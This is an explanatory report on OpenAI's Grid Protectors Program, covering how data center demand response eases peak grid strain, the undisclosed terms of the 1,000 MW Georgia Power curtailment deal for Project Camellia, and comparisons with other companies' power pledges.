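# OpenAI's Grid Protectors Program: cutting data center power demand when the grid is strained

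## Why do data centers strain the grid at peak hours, and what is demand response?

OpenAI launched the Grid Protectors Program on 2 November 2026, pledging that its future data center campuses in the United States will use less electricity when local grids are under strain. The first is Project Camellia, a planned 3.2-gigawatt campus in Effingham County, Georgia, where the utility Georgia Power may cut supply by up to 1 gigawatt.

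Utilities have made deals of this kind, known as demand response, with factories for decades, but data centers have mostly not taken part. A utility would want them to participate because of how engineers decide the size of a grid.

### Power, energy and the peak

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity. Grid planners measure it in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that draws 100 MW for a full day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh). One gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 to 1 million homes, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). By that estimate, Project Camellia at full draw would use as much power as roughly 2.4 to 3.2 million homes.

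Grids store very little electricity, so power plants have to match what customers use, second by second. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 cycles a second. If it drops far enough, plants and equipment disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Operators prevent this by deliberately cutting power to some neighborhoods. Batteries now help for a few hours at a time, but the grid still needs enough supply for the most strained hour of the year.

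That hour usually comes on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of the peaks the US system can handle occur less than once a year on average. Planners also add a reserve margin above the forecast peak, which is extra capacity in case a plant breaks down or the weather is more extreme than forecast. A common benchmark is 15 percent, though the right number varies by region and season.

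As a result, a lot of equipment sits idle most of the year, but customers still pay for it. Load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, is a measure of how fully the equipment is used. A utility whose customers use 5,500 MW on average and 10,000 MW at the peak has a load factor of 55%.

Unlike a household, a data center draws about as much power at 3 a.m. in April as at 5 p.m. in August. For most of the year, this steady demand should help the utility. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, compares it to a busy airline route, where reliable passenger numbers let the airline charge less per seat. But a data center strains the grid by running through the few hours when everyone else's demand is highest. Hot weather can add slightly to the strain because the cooling works harder. Norris and colleagues cite an industry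 estimate that cooling takes 30% to 40% of a data center's energy.

AI data centers' power demand is not perfectly steady. Their server load can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated maximum within a second, according to the IEA. On-site batteries can smooth these swings, which are a separate problem from the yearly peak.

### A worked example

A hypothetical utility has a peak demand of 10,000 MW and 11,500 MW of capacity, exactly enough for its 15% reserve margin. A developer asks it to connect a 1,000 MW data center that will run around the clock.

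Suppose first that the data center is firm load, meaning the utility commits to meeting all of its demand in every hour, including the peak hour. Peak demand rises to 11,000 MW. With the reserve, the utility needs 12,650 MW of capacity, so it has to build or buy another 1,150 MW, about the output of one large gas-fired plant.

Now suppose the data center is partly flexible load and cuts its power use by a third, to 667 MW, in the 50 hours of the year when demand is highest. Peak demand is then 10,667 MW, and the utility needs only 767 MW of new capacity.

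| Case | Peak demand (MW) | Capacity needed (MW) | New capacity (MW) | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 10,000 | 11,500 | none | 55% |
| Data center as firm load | 11,000 | 12,650 | 1,150 | 59% |
| Data center drops by a third in the top 50 hours | 10,667 | 12,267 | 767 | 61% |

Over the year, the data center uses about 16,700 MWh less than the 8.76 million MWh it would otherwise use. Flexible load is attractive because this 0.19% cut in energy use reduces the new capacity needed by a third.

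The utility still has to build two thirds of the new capacity that firm service would have required, and cutting power for 50 hours may not be enough to get the full saving. In the 51st-highest hour, the data center is back at 1,000 MW. If other customers are using 9,800 MW then, total demand reaches 10,800 MW and the saving in new capacity shrinks from 383 MW to 230 MW. The full saving requires other customers' demand to have fallen to 9,667 MW by that hour. Planners check this with a load duration curve, which ranks the hours of the year from highest demand to lowest. If the curve is steep, a few brief cuts can avoid a lot of new capacity. To avoid new capacity altogether, this data center would have to shut down completely in the top hour and reduce its use in every hour when other customers use more than 9,000 MW.

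The saving also exists only if planners trust the cut to happen. A utility that doubts it will build the 1,150 MW anyway.

Similarly, the slowest and most expensive grid upgrades tend to be those needed to carry power under the most stressed conditions, so a customer who insists on full power at the peak is far more likely to trigger the need for new transformers, circuit breakers and heavier lines. By mid-2024, buyers waited two to five years for a transformer, up from less than one year in 2020, according to a federal advisory council that Norris and colleagues cite. Those researchers did a more careful version of the capacity calculation for 22 of the largest US grid areas and found room for tens of gigawatts of new load that could accept brief cuts.

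### How much demand is coming

The research firm BloombergNEF expects US data centers to be able to draw 118 GW by 2030 and 194 GW by 2035, according to its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). The country's winter peak in 2024 was about 694 GW. Installed data center capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, Utility Dive reported, so reaching 118 GW in five years means adding about 14 GW a year. The most the US grid has ever connected in one year is 10 GW, according to BloombergNEF, which expects on-site gas plants to fill much of the gap.

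New data centers are also much larger than old ones. BloombergNEF found in late 2025 that only a tenth of existing US data centers exceeded 50 MW, while most of those in development exceeded 100 MW. A utility can easily absorb a 20 MW customer, but a 1,000 MW customer changes what it plans to build.

All of these forecasts are uncertain. BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2035 by 83% in less than eight months, from 106 GW in December 2025. Companies that have never built a data center are proposing 52 of the 100 largest announced US projects. According to Utility Dive, the consultancy Grid Strategies argued in late 2025 that data centers would more likely add 65 GW of load by 2030 than the 90 GW utilities forecast. But forecasts can also be too low, as the installed total in 2025 was 16% above what BloombergNEF had predicted.

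Forecasts also show data centers using a growing share of US electricity, and they differ about as widely. BloombergNEF expects the share to rise from 5.9% today to about 20% by the middle of the next decade, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. The Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future* cites an estimate of 11.8% by 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center.

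The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centers worldwide will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (a billion MWh) a year by 2030, double today's level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). This projection is from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026) and is slightly higher than the 950 terawatt-hours in the IEA's earlier report. The agency also counts 93 large "AI factories", its term for data centers designed specifically for AI, with a projected total of around 50 GW (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). They average more than 500 MW each.

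The American and global projections are hard to reconcile. If 118 GW of US data centers ran at full power all year, they would use about 1,030 terawatt-hours, more than the IEA expects all data centers worldwide to use. This is surely partly because data centers draw less than their rated maximum. Operators fill the buildings with servers gradually, and the IEA notes that they often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. The two forecasters probably also disagree about how much will be built. The uncertainty is expensive for utilities, which have to decide years ahead whether to build for the rated maximum or for something lower.

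### Who builds, who operates and who regulates

In Georgia, the same company, Georgia Power, owns power plants and wires and sells electricity directly to homes and businesses. Its parent, Southern Company, balances supply and demand across its utilities in the Southeast.

The Georgia Public Service Commission (Georgia PSC), an elected body of five members, reviews what Georgia Power plans to build and sets the rates it charges customers. When the company raised its forecast of demand growth through the winter of 2030/2031 to about 17 times its previous figure, the commission responded by approving 1.4 GW of gas-fired capacity. In February 2026, the Department of Energy closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and its sister company Alabama Power to add more than 16 GW.

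The grid operator PJM runs the power system across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., but doesn't own the plants or the wires. It tells plants when to run, operates the wholesale power markets, and holds auctions to secure enough capacity for future peaks. Customers who promise to cut their demand can compete in those auctions alongside power plants. In December 2025, BloombergNEF forecast that data centers in PJM would reach 31 GW by 2030, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities.

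The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, so PJM needs its approval for market rules. States regulate retail sales. An AI company that offers flexible power use in Georgia therefore negotiates with one utility under one state commission, while in PJM it must also follow market rules that FERC oversees.

### Demand response, and why data centers stayed out

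The classic form of demand response is the interruptible rate. A steel mill or chemical plant pays a lower price all year, and in return the utility may order it to cut its power use when supply runs short. Each cut is called a curtailment, and in a mild year there may be none. In the household version, the utility gives customers a bill credit and may raise their thermostat setting by a few degrees on a hot afternoon or briefly switch off their water heater. Each home frees up perhaps a kilowatt, so matching the 333 MW cut in the worked example would take roughly a third of a million homes.

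By 2023, programs run by US grid operators had enrolled 33 GW of demand response and utilities' retail programs had enrolled 31 GW, with some overlap. Businesses supplied nearly 70% of the retail capacity. Participation equaled 10.1% of peak demand in MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, but 1.4% in SPP, which covers the central plains. Growth had stalled in the mid-2010s, when capacity was cheap, planners expected a surplus and market rules were getting stricter. Norris and colleagues, who collect these figures, think rising demand and higher capacity prices will probably revive growth.

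In 2010, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described data centers as good candidates for demand response, and in 2012 they found that data centers could typically cut their load by 10% within 6 to 15 minutes. Few operators took part. The programs were designed for factories, while data center operators sell uninterrupted service under contracts that penalize downtime, and the payments were usually too small to justify the risk. Many sites also rent space to several tenants, so the landlord would have to get all of them to agree and then divide the payment.

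David Mytton, a veteran of the data center business, dismissed the whole literature as "academic research being completely disconnected from commercial realities." Sharma Frank quotes the remark and calls it a fair account of the industry at the time, but argues that new software can change this. She advises Emerald AI, a startup that develops such software, so her optimism calls for some caution, though her concession about the past is easier to accept.

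One exception is Google, which has put off non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in places including Oregon, Nebraska and the US Southeast. Governments have also looked to data centers as a last resort. Before Winter Storm Fern, the US energy secretary wrote to grid operators about using backup generators at data centers and other industrial sites to prevent blackouts, and several requested and received orders to do so.

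Whether AI makes data centers better candidates for demand response depends on the kind of work they do. Training, which builds a model over weeks or months, can in principle pause for an hour without users noticing, and Norris and colleagues base much of their case on this. But speakers at an industry event in June 2026 warned that AI companies cannot easily save a training run when something interrupts it, according to S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026). The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a sudden loss of power is different from a slowdown with notice. Inference is harder to pause or slow because it runs the finished model for people who are waiting for an answer. One industry estimate from 2024 attributes 60% of a model's yearly energy use to inference and 30% to training.

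## What did OpenAI promise, and how does it compare with other companies' pledges?

OpenAI has agreed to let one utility, Georgia Power, cut the power supply to one planned campus. For its other future campuses, OpenAI so far only intends to negotiate similar terms under the Grid Protectors Program. The program also seems to leave out most of the computing capacity OpenAI has planned, because other companies are building or will own the sites.

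### The announcement of 2 November

In *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, OpenAI promised to work with utilities, regulators and policymakers on arrangements for its future campuses to use less electricity when the grid is strained, such as during a northern cold snap or a southern heat wave. It said it wanted this flexibility to become a resource that utilities can call on.

OpenAI's firm commitments in the announcement concern Project Camellia. The company will pay the full cost of the infrastructure and electric service that the campus needs, and its agreement with Georgia Power includes up to 1,000 MW of demand response, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). That is just under a third of the campus's planned 3.2 GW. The Georgia PSC's staff approved the power contract in August and added new protections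 for other customers, as Kann and Swartz reported in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026). The campus will need about as much power as three reactors at Georgia Power's Plant Vogtle produce.

The phrase "up to" matters especially in the early years, because Georgia Power will deliver the 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032, and a campus can't give back power it isn't using yet. If the first phase drew 600 MW, for example, the utility could recover at most 600 MW.

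OpenAI compared 1,000 MW to the average demand of roughly 700,000 households, more households than Washington, D.C., and Boston have combined. But the utility would want the cut at the peak, when homes running air conditioners or heaters draw well above their average, so 1,000 MW would cover fewer homes.

The announcement also cited Georgia Power's projection that customers will save about $950 million a year from 2029, or at least $15 a month for a typical household. That estimate covers the utility's whole portfolio of large-load agreements and expected growth, including Project Camellia, so it doesn't measure the value of the power cuts.

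Outside Georgia, OpenAI committed to much less. According to Geman (2026), in the Axios article *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, the company said its "ambition" is to make flexibility a core part of future campuses. The arrangements will vary by campus, and OpenAI will announce each one as it is finalized. OpenAI and each utility still have to agree on how much demand the campus can cut, how quickly and for how long.

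A utility can't plan around the pledge until it knows these terms:

- The amount determines how much new capacity the utility can avoid building, as in the worked example earlier.
- The speed determines which emergencies the cut can help with. A cut that takes several hours to arrange is useful in a heat wave that forecasters saw coming, and useless when a large power plant fails without warning.
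- The duration has to match the peak. Cold-weather demand can stay high for a whole morning, and a campus that could hold its cut for only an hour would return to full power in the middle of it.

The utility will also want to know how many times a year it can call for a cut, and what OpenAI owes if it doesn't reduce its power use.

According to Newsroom America's paraphrase, OpenAI acknowledged that flexibility cannot replace investment in new energy supply and transmission. For example, the finished Project Camellia campus would still draw 2.2 GW at the peak even if Georgia Power used the full 1,000 MW of flexibility. With the 15% reserve margin from the earlier example, the utility would need about 2.5 GW of capacity to serve the campus, compared with about 3.7 GW if the whole campus were firm load.

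### How the promise developed

The idea first appeared in *Stargate Community*, a plan OpenAI published in January 2026. Stargate is the company's program to build AI data centers in the United States, with a target of 10 GW by 2029. OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at every Stargate site, so that its operations would not raise local electricity prices.

Flexible load was one of several ways the company might keep that promise, along with paying for the new generation and grid upgrades its campuses require and planning early with utilities and regulators. On flexibility, OpenAI said only that it would work with utilities and grid operators to "develop strategies" for reducing power use when they forecast a peak or grid stress. It did not say how much it would cut or at which sites.

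The plan's examples from existing projects were all about supply and payment:

- In Wisconsin, OpenAI's partners were working with the utility WEC Energy Group on new generation, including solar power and batteries, and paying for it through a dedicated electricity rate.
- In Michigan, the project was financing battery storage to supplement the existing power plants of the utility DTE Energy.
- In Milam County, Texas, the developer SB Energy planned to build enough generation and storage to supply most of the campus's power.

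None of these examples included an agreement to reduce the computers' power use during a shortage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of the plan were still unclear.

In July, OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) applied the idea to a specific campus, Project Camellia, which it described as one of the first data centers designed to reduce its power use before high demand affects residential customers. The company also promised that an independent firm would audit the project's commitments every year and that the results would be public. It planned to write the commitments into a Georgia Community Compact, shaped by residents' comments. The post still gave no figure for how much the campus would reduce its power use.

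OpenAI made a vaguer promise in Texas. In an August letter to Governor Greg Abbott, who had set out standards for AI data centers in the state, OpenAI (2026) promised to work with utilities and ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, to run its projects "responsibly during periods of system stress". This promise doesn't require OpenAI to use less power, because the company could also keep it by starting backup generators or sharing its operating plans with ERCOT.

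The November program attached a figure of 1,000 MW to the Georgia promise and presented the arrangement as a starting point for campuses elsewhere. Three days later, OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a National Community Compact and a set of policy proposals. OpenAI promised to create a local compact for each future campus it owns and operates, report progress annually, and publish each site's electricity and water use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). It also promised to provide financial assurances before major spending on a campus begins, to protect other customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels the project.

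The compact was also more specific about who controls the power cuts under the Georgia agreement. In July, OpenAI had described a campus that would reduce its own consumption. In November, it said Georgia Power could cut deliveries by up to 1,000 MW during high demand, which a utility can rely on much more than a reduction the customer offers.

OpenAI went from developing strategies to a signed contract in less than a year, which is fast for this industry, but almost all of that progress was in Georgia. For other sites, it promised in January to work with utilities on strategies for reducing power use, and in November to work with them on the terms for doing so.

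### Which campuses the program covers

OpenAI has described the scope of its promises in several ways. The November program is for "future campuses", and Geman reports that it applies to US campuses that OpenAI directly develops. The compact covers future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. In Texas, the company promised to cover the infrastructure costs of "OpenAI-developed projects".

These categories overlap, but a company can develop a campus that someone else ends up owning or running. That might happen with Project Camellia, which OpenAI is designing and developing. OpenAI said in July that significant work remained on the project's financing and operating model. The company cites its Georgia agreement as a model either way. If a later campus had mixed ownership, it would be unclear which promises applied.

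The largest of these sites is the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 GW-IT there. This unit measures only the power that reaches the computing equipment, so the campus will draw more than 8 GW once cooling and other losses are included. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, so it would be hard to describe the campus as one that OpenAI directly develops.

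OpenAI made other promises in Ohio. SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines that the data center needs, and OpenAI will publish a yearly report that includes the project's energy use. But the August announcement included no commitment to cut power use when the grid is strained.

The Ohio campus is a large omission. Its first 800 MW should be available in 2028, mostly through the utility AEP's existing infrastructure. Beyond that, the campus will need new power plants, including gas-fired ones, and new transmission lines. If OpenAI accepted the same proportional cut as in Georgia, the campus would free up at least 2.5 GW at full size, two and a half times the Georgia amount.

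Leasing seems to me a weak reason for leaving a campus out of the program. It does make power cuts harder to arrange, because SB Energy will run the building while OpenAI decides which computing jobs can wait, so a utility would need both to cooperate. But OpenAI is the customer for the whole 8 GW-IT, so SB Energy has only one tenant to bargain with, and a lease could specify when the tenant must reduce its power use and who pays for the lost computing time.

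 Ownership doesn't change what the computers can do.

Abilene, Texas, falls outside the program because it isn't a future campus. The first Stargate site, developed with the cloud company Oracle, it already trains and runs OpenAI's models. The January plan applies to Abilene but treated flexibility as an option. OpenAI also lists sites with partners in Shackelford County, Texas, and in New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin. Microsoft's own community commitments apply at the campuses it builds for OpenAI. The Milam County campus is harder to classify because OpenAI says it is developing the site together with SB Energy.

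The Georgia contract clearly covers only a small part of OpenAI's planned capacity. In January, OpenAI said it had planned well over half of its 10 GW target, with sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. Adding 8 GW in Ohio and 3.2 GW at Project Camellia in Georgia brings the total to more than 16 GW. Project Camellia is less than a fifth of that, and the 1 GW that Georgia Power can cut is about 6%. These shares are rough because the total mixes different measures of capacity and includes projects that may change.

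OpenAI's policy proposals partly address this gap. They call for industry rules that would protect residents regardless of who builds a nearby campus, and for easier grid connections for campuses that can safely reduce their power use. If lawmakers and regulators adopted these rules, they would also cover leased sites. In the meantime, OpenAI could ask its landlords to agree to the terms it accepted in Georgia.

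### How other companies' pledges compare

Many of the industry's recent pledges are about who pays for electricity. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its AI data centers' rates high enough to cover the full cost of new generation, transmission and grid upgrades, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed in February to cover electricity costs. On 5 November, Google promised to pay the full electricity costs of a planned $17 billion data center in Wyoming and to finance the related grid upgrades, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026).

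OpenAI has made both cost pledges and flexibility pledges in Georgia, and the two solve different problems. A company can keep a cost pledge and still draw full power during the most strained hour of the year, and paying for a power plant doesn't make it available before construction finishes.

The closest match to OpenAI's Georgia agreement is Google's March 2026 announcement that it had arranged 1 GW of demand response with five utilities. The total equals OpenAI's maximum in Georgia, but it averages 200 MW per utility. OpenAI's gigawatt is all with Georgia Power, which makes it more likely to change what that utility builds. It also leaves Georgia Power more exposed if the cut fails, since the utility would be short by up to the output of a large reactor when the grid is already strained.

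Google has also postponed non-urgent computing during past grid emergencies. Project Camellia won't receive its first power until 2028, so OpenAI can't show that it can cut demand there before then.

In October 2026, Google agreed to pay other electricity customers to cut their use, through a deal with Voltus, a company that organizes demand response. The advantage for Google is that its own computers keep running, whereas OpenAI agreed in Georgia to accept interruptions at its own campus. Paying other customers can help the grid as much as a cut at a data center if they are located where their savings relieve the same shortage. But someone has to estimate how much power those customers would have used otherwise, which is harder than reading a meter.

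The table compares commitments that companies have made about their own data centers.

| Commitment | Amount | Signed or promised | Who triggers the cut | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Project Camellia | Up to 1 GW of 3.2 GW | Signed | Georgia Power | Maximum cut and delivery dates; critics call the contract secret |
| OpenAI, other future campuses | Not yet set | Stated ambition | Each utility and OpenAI must agree | General aims, with details to follow for each campus |
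| OpenAI, PORTS-Pike | No cut in the August announcement | Lease agreement, with no promise to cut power | No trigger in the announcement | Campus size, lease length and cost promises |
| Google, March 2026 | 1 GW across five utilities | Agreements with utilities | The utilities, under demand response | Total amount and number of utilities |
| Microsoft, January 2026 | Full cost of new supply and grid upgrades | Promised | Does not apply to a cost pledge | The pledge, with many details unclear at the time |
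| Anthropic, February 2026 | Electricity costs | Promised | Does not apply to a cost pledge | The pledge |

John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, thinks data center companies have stopped defending "five nines", the idea that a data center must be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. He told Geman that another large data center company had been defending it about a year earlier, but "I don't think anybody's doing that now."

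Google's agreements partly support McCarrick's view, as does the consortium for flexible data centers that Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and Emerald AI launched in September. But OpenAI and Nvidia plan to publish a technical paper about achieving higher availability and longer periods between interruptions at the Ohio campus. These goals are compatible with planned cuts, but they suggest that AI companies still value uninterrupted computing highly and will want tight limits on when a utility can reduce their power.

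Those limits are hard for outsiders to judge in Georgia. When the Georgia PSC's staff approved the power contract, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, called the process "tumultuous and secretive" in a press release by Winckler, *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*.

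## What does the Georgia contract let the utility do?

Under a 25-year agreement, Georgia Power can reduce the power it delivers to Project Camellia by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. The two companies have published almost none of the terms that determine how useful this will be, such as how much warning OpenAI gets and how long each cut can last. Georgia Power's published tariffs for other flexible customers give some idea of what the contract probably covers.

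### The campus and its local approvals

OpenAI plans to build Project Camellia on roughly 1,400 acres of the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, about 45 minutes from Savannah. The site was already zoned for industrial use for a warehouse project. OpenAI is leading the design. Georgia Power will deliver the power in phases from 2028 to 2032, but neither company gave the size of each phase in its July announcement.

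*OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* (Lannigan, 2026) put the cost at $20 billion. That is about $6 million per megawatt, so the figure almost certainly excludes most of the AI chips, which usually cost more than the buildings that house them.

The campus needs one more local approval. On 17 November, the Effingham County Commission approved a preliminary site plan for six buildings with 4 million square feet of floor space. The vote was unanimous, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). This was the second of three reviews, according to Van Brimmer's *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (2026). The third will cover a more detailed development plan. Workers are already preparing the site, and OpenAI expects to start construction in early 2027.

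Opponents have filed three lawsuits, including one in November that alleges conspiracy and racketeering. In October, plaintiffs asked a judge to void the project's land deal without a trial, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026). They allege that the county's development authority broke open-meetings and public-records laws. If they win, OpenAI could lose the site but still have its power contract.

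The commission also postponed a decision on a data center moratorium until January and scheduled a December vote on whether to require a public meeting before it approves a new data center. Both measures are about future projects. Project Camellia met the existing zoning rules, so the county did not have to hold a public meeting for it.

### What is public about the power cuts

When OpenAI announced the campus in July, Georgia Power (2026) said that OpenAI would reduce its power use in times of high demand, and that the utility would be able to reduce the energy it delivers "during certain times". The utility's control was therefore part of the deal from the start, although OpenAI did not describe it clearly until November.

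The two descriptions would lead to different results if the campus failed to respond. In most demand response, the utility sends an instruction and the customer lowers its own power use. Some utilities can also disconnect equipment themselves. To do that at a campus, a utility has to open circuit breakers, because it can't lower the site's power gradually. This would cut off whole sections of the site, including any computers OpenAI wanted to keep running. Georgia Power hasn't said whether it could do this at Project Camellia.

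It also hasn't defined "certain times". The stated purpose is to support grid stability and reliability, which would cover a summer peak or the sudden failure of a large power plant. It's less clear whether Georgia Power could also call for a cut when it has enough supply but would have to run expensive plants to meet demand. A contract that allowed this would probably lead to many more cuts.

| Term | What the companies have made public |
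|---|---|
| Maximum cut | 1,000 MW |
| Length of the agreement | 25 years |
| Who calls for a cut | Georgia Power |
| Conditions for a cut | High demand or a threat to reliability, with no exact threshold |
| Notice before a cut | Nothing |
| Speed of the reduction once it starts | Nothing |
| Maximum length of each cut | Nothing |
| Maximum number of cuts a year | Nothing |
| Payment or credit to OpenAI | Nothing |
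| Penalty for failing to comply | Nothing |
| Amount available before the last phase opens | Nothing |

The contract presumably settles most of these terms. Georgia Power must submit contracts with customers this large to the Georgia PSC for review, but it redacted all of this one, according to a Sierra Club organizer quoted in NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*.

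The limit on the number of cuts could matter as much as their size. If the contract allowed ten four-hour cuts a year, two weeks with a cut every weekday would use them all. They could run out faster in cold weather, when demand often peaks in both the morning and the evening. After that, Georgia Power would have to treat the campus as firm load for the rest of the year.

OpenAI would lose little energy under such a limit. Ten four-hour cuts of 1,000 MW add up to 40,000 MWh, about 0.14% of what the finished campus would use in a year at full power.

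If the penalty for missing a cut is less than the value of the computing time OpenAI would lose by complying, the company would save money by ignoring the request. Some contracts deal with this by charging a very high price for every megawatt above the agreed level, or by taking back credits the customer has already earned.

Any payment to OpenAI would also affect other customers, because utilities usually recover the cost of demand response credits through the rates everyone pays. A large credit would offset part of what Georgia Power saves by building fewer plants.

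### How much power a cut would free up

A 1,000 MW cut would reduce the campus's demand at full size by 31%, to 2,200 MW. Georgia Power calls the agreement one of the country's largest demand response commitments from a single facility. That's plausible, since 1,000 MW equals about 3% of all the demand response that US grid operators had enrolled by 2023.

It's harder to work out how much Georgia Power could cut before the campus is finished. The phrase "up to 1,000 MW" is compatible with at least three arrangements:

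- **A fixed amount.** OpenAI reduces its demand by 1,000 MW from whatever level it is using, or shuts down completely if it is using less than that.
- **A fixed share.** OpenAI reduces its demand by 31%, whatever the size of the campus at the time.
- **A fixed ceiling.** OpenAI reduces its demand to 2,200 MW, however much it was using before.

All three give the same result at 3,200 MW but differ a lot at lower demand. The levels in this table are hypothetical.

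| Campus demand before the cut (MW) | Cut under a fixed amount (MW) | Cut under a fixed share (MW) | Cut under a fixed ceiling (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 188 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 2,600 | 1,000 | 813 | 400 |
| 3,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under a fixed ceiling, Georgia Power couldn't cut the campus's power use until it passed 2,200 MW. The ceiling would still help with long-term planning, because the utility would only need enough capacity to serve 2,200 MW at the peak. But it would give no relief in the early phases, when Georgia Power will also be trying to finish many new power plants.

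A fixed maximum cut would help Georgia Power most, but during a small first phase, OpenAI would have to shut down the entire campus whenever the utility called for the full amount. OpenAI probably wouldn't accept that. A reasonable compromise would be to raise the maximum as each phase opens, and the contract may well include this.

The choice would still matter after 2032, because data centers usually draw less than their rated maximum. If the finished campus typically used 2,600 MW, a fixed ceiling would cut its use by only 400 MW, leaving anyone who counted on 1,000 MW of relief 600 MW short.

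OpenAI's comparison with 700,000 households is accurate as an average. Dividing 1,000 MW by 700,000 gives about 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per household. WSB-TV reports that Georgia Power's typical residential customer uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which also works out to an average of about 1.4 kW. The utility has 2.8 million customers, including businesses.

The number of homes would be much smaller at peak demand. If each home drew 3.5 kW on a hot afternoon, 1,000 MW would supply about 286,000 homes. The number could be even lower on a freezing morning, because homes with electric heating can draw more than that.

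### How Georgia Power's other flexible customers are treated

Georgia Power already has several arrangements for businesses that can reduce their demand. The most similar to OpenAI's commitment is the *Curtailable Load* rider, an optional addition to a customer's normal rate. Under the January 2025 version, a business agrees to reduce its demand by at least 200 kW when the utility asks.

Each business signs its own agreement, which sets how long a cut can last and how many hours of cuts the utility can call for in a year. The business must also show every year that it can make the reduction.

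Georgia Power introduced another tariff in November 2025, for large customers that install their own backup equipment, such as generators. The utility can call on this equipment to reduce how much power the site takes from the grid. Again, each contract sets how many hours in a row the utility can do this and how many times a year. A business on this tariff can't also join the Curtailable Load rider, presumably because the utility would otherwise pay twice for the same reduction.

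Some businesses respond to prices instead. The hour-ahead version of Georgia Power's *Real Time Pricing*, dated August 2023, gives customers with a peak demand of at least 5,000 kW each hour's price at least 60 minutes in advance. Customers with a peak of 250 kW or more can choose a day-ahead version. A high price encourages a business to use less electricity, but the business can pay it and keep running, so Georgia Power can't plan on that reduction as confidently as on one it has the right to order. Customers on either version can also agree to interruptions under a separate rider, Demand Plus Energy Credit.

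These tariffs suggest that the Project Camellia contract has a limit on the hours per cut, a yearly limit and some kind of test. Georgia Power negotiates the numbers with each customer, so the tariffs don't list them. It hasn't said whether OpenAI's commitment uses one of these tariffs or has its own terms.

Leaving the numbers to a private agreement is therefore normal for this kind of service, but it matters much more for a customer of this size. OpenAI's maximum cut is 5,000 times the 200 kW minimum under the Curtailable Load rider. If a small business falls 10% short of a 200 kW cut, Georgia Power is missing 20 kW, a negligible amount for a utility. If Project Camellia fell 10% short of its maximum cut, Georgia Power would be missing 100 MW.

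A yearly test would also be more complicated. If 1,000 MW of demand disappeared at once, supply would exceed demand and the grid's frequency would rise until power plants reduced their output. The utility would probably want to schedule the test in advance and lower the campus's demand in steps. It would also need to restore the demand gradually, since 1,000 MW returning at once could cause a shortage.

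### The campus will not send 1,000 MW to the grid

The agreement requires OpenAI to use less power, and even during a full cut the finished campus could still draw 2,200 MW from the grid. The blog Live in the Future wrongly describes a "reverse-flow provision" under which OpenAI would provide up to 1,000 MW "back to Georgia Power's grid", and calls it unprecedented in the history of American electricity. The blog's estimate of the campus's energy use, 17.8% of Georgia's total retail electricity sales in 2024, is reasonable.

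The mistake is understandable because Georgia Power announced that OpenAI would "provide" 1,000 MW of demand response, and utilities often call demand response a resource, as if it were a power plant. Using 1,000 MW less also helps balance supply and demand about as much as generating 1,000 MW more.

Exporting power would require far more equipment, because the campus would need 4,200 MW of its own generation to run at full size and still send 1,000 MW to the grid. OpenAI could use on-site generators or batteries to help make the agreed cut, but they would replace only some of the power the campus normally takes from Georgia Power.

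Georgia Power does have a tariff for customers who want to supply electricity to the grid. The utility gives them a monthly bill credit in exchange for using their generating equipment. The equipment must have a reliable fuel supply and meet the regulations for running outside emergencies, which many backup generators don't.

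## Who checks the Georgia contract, and can the promises be enforced?

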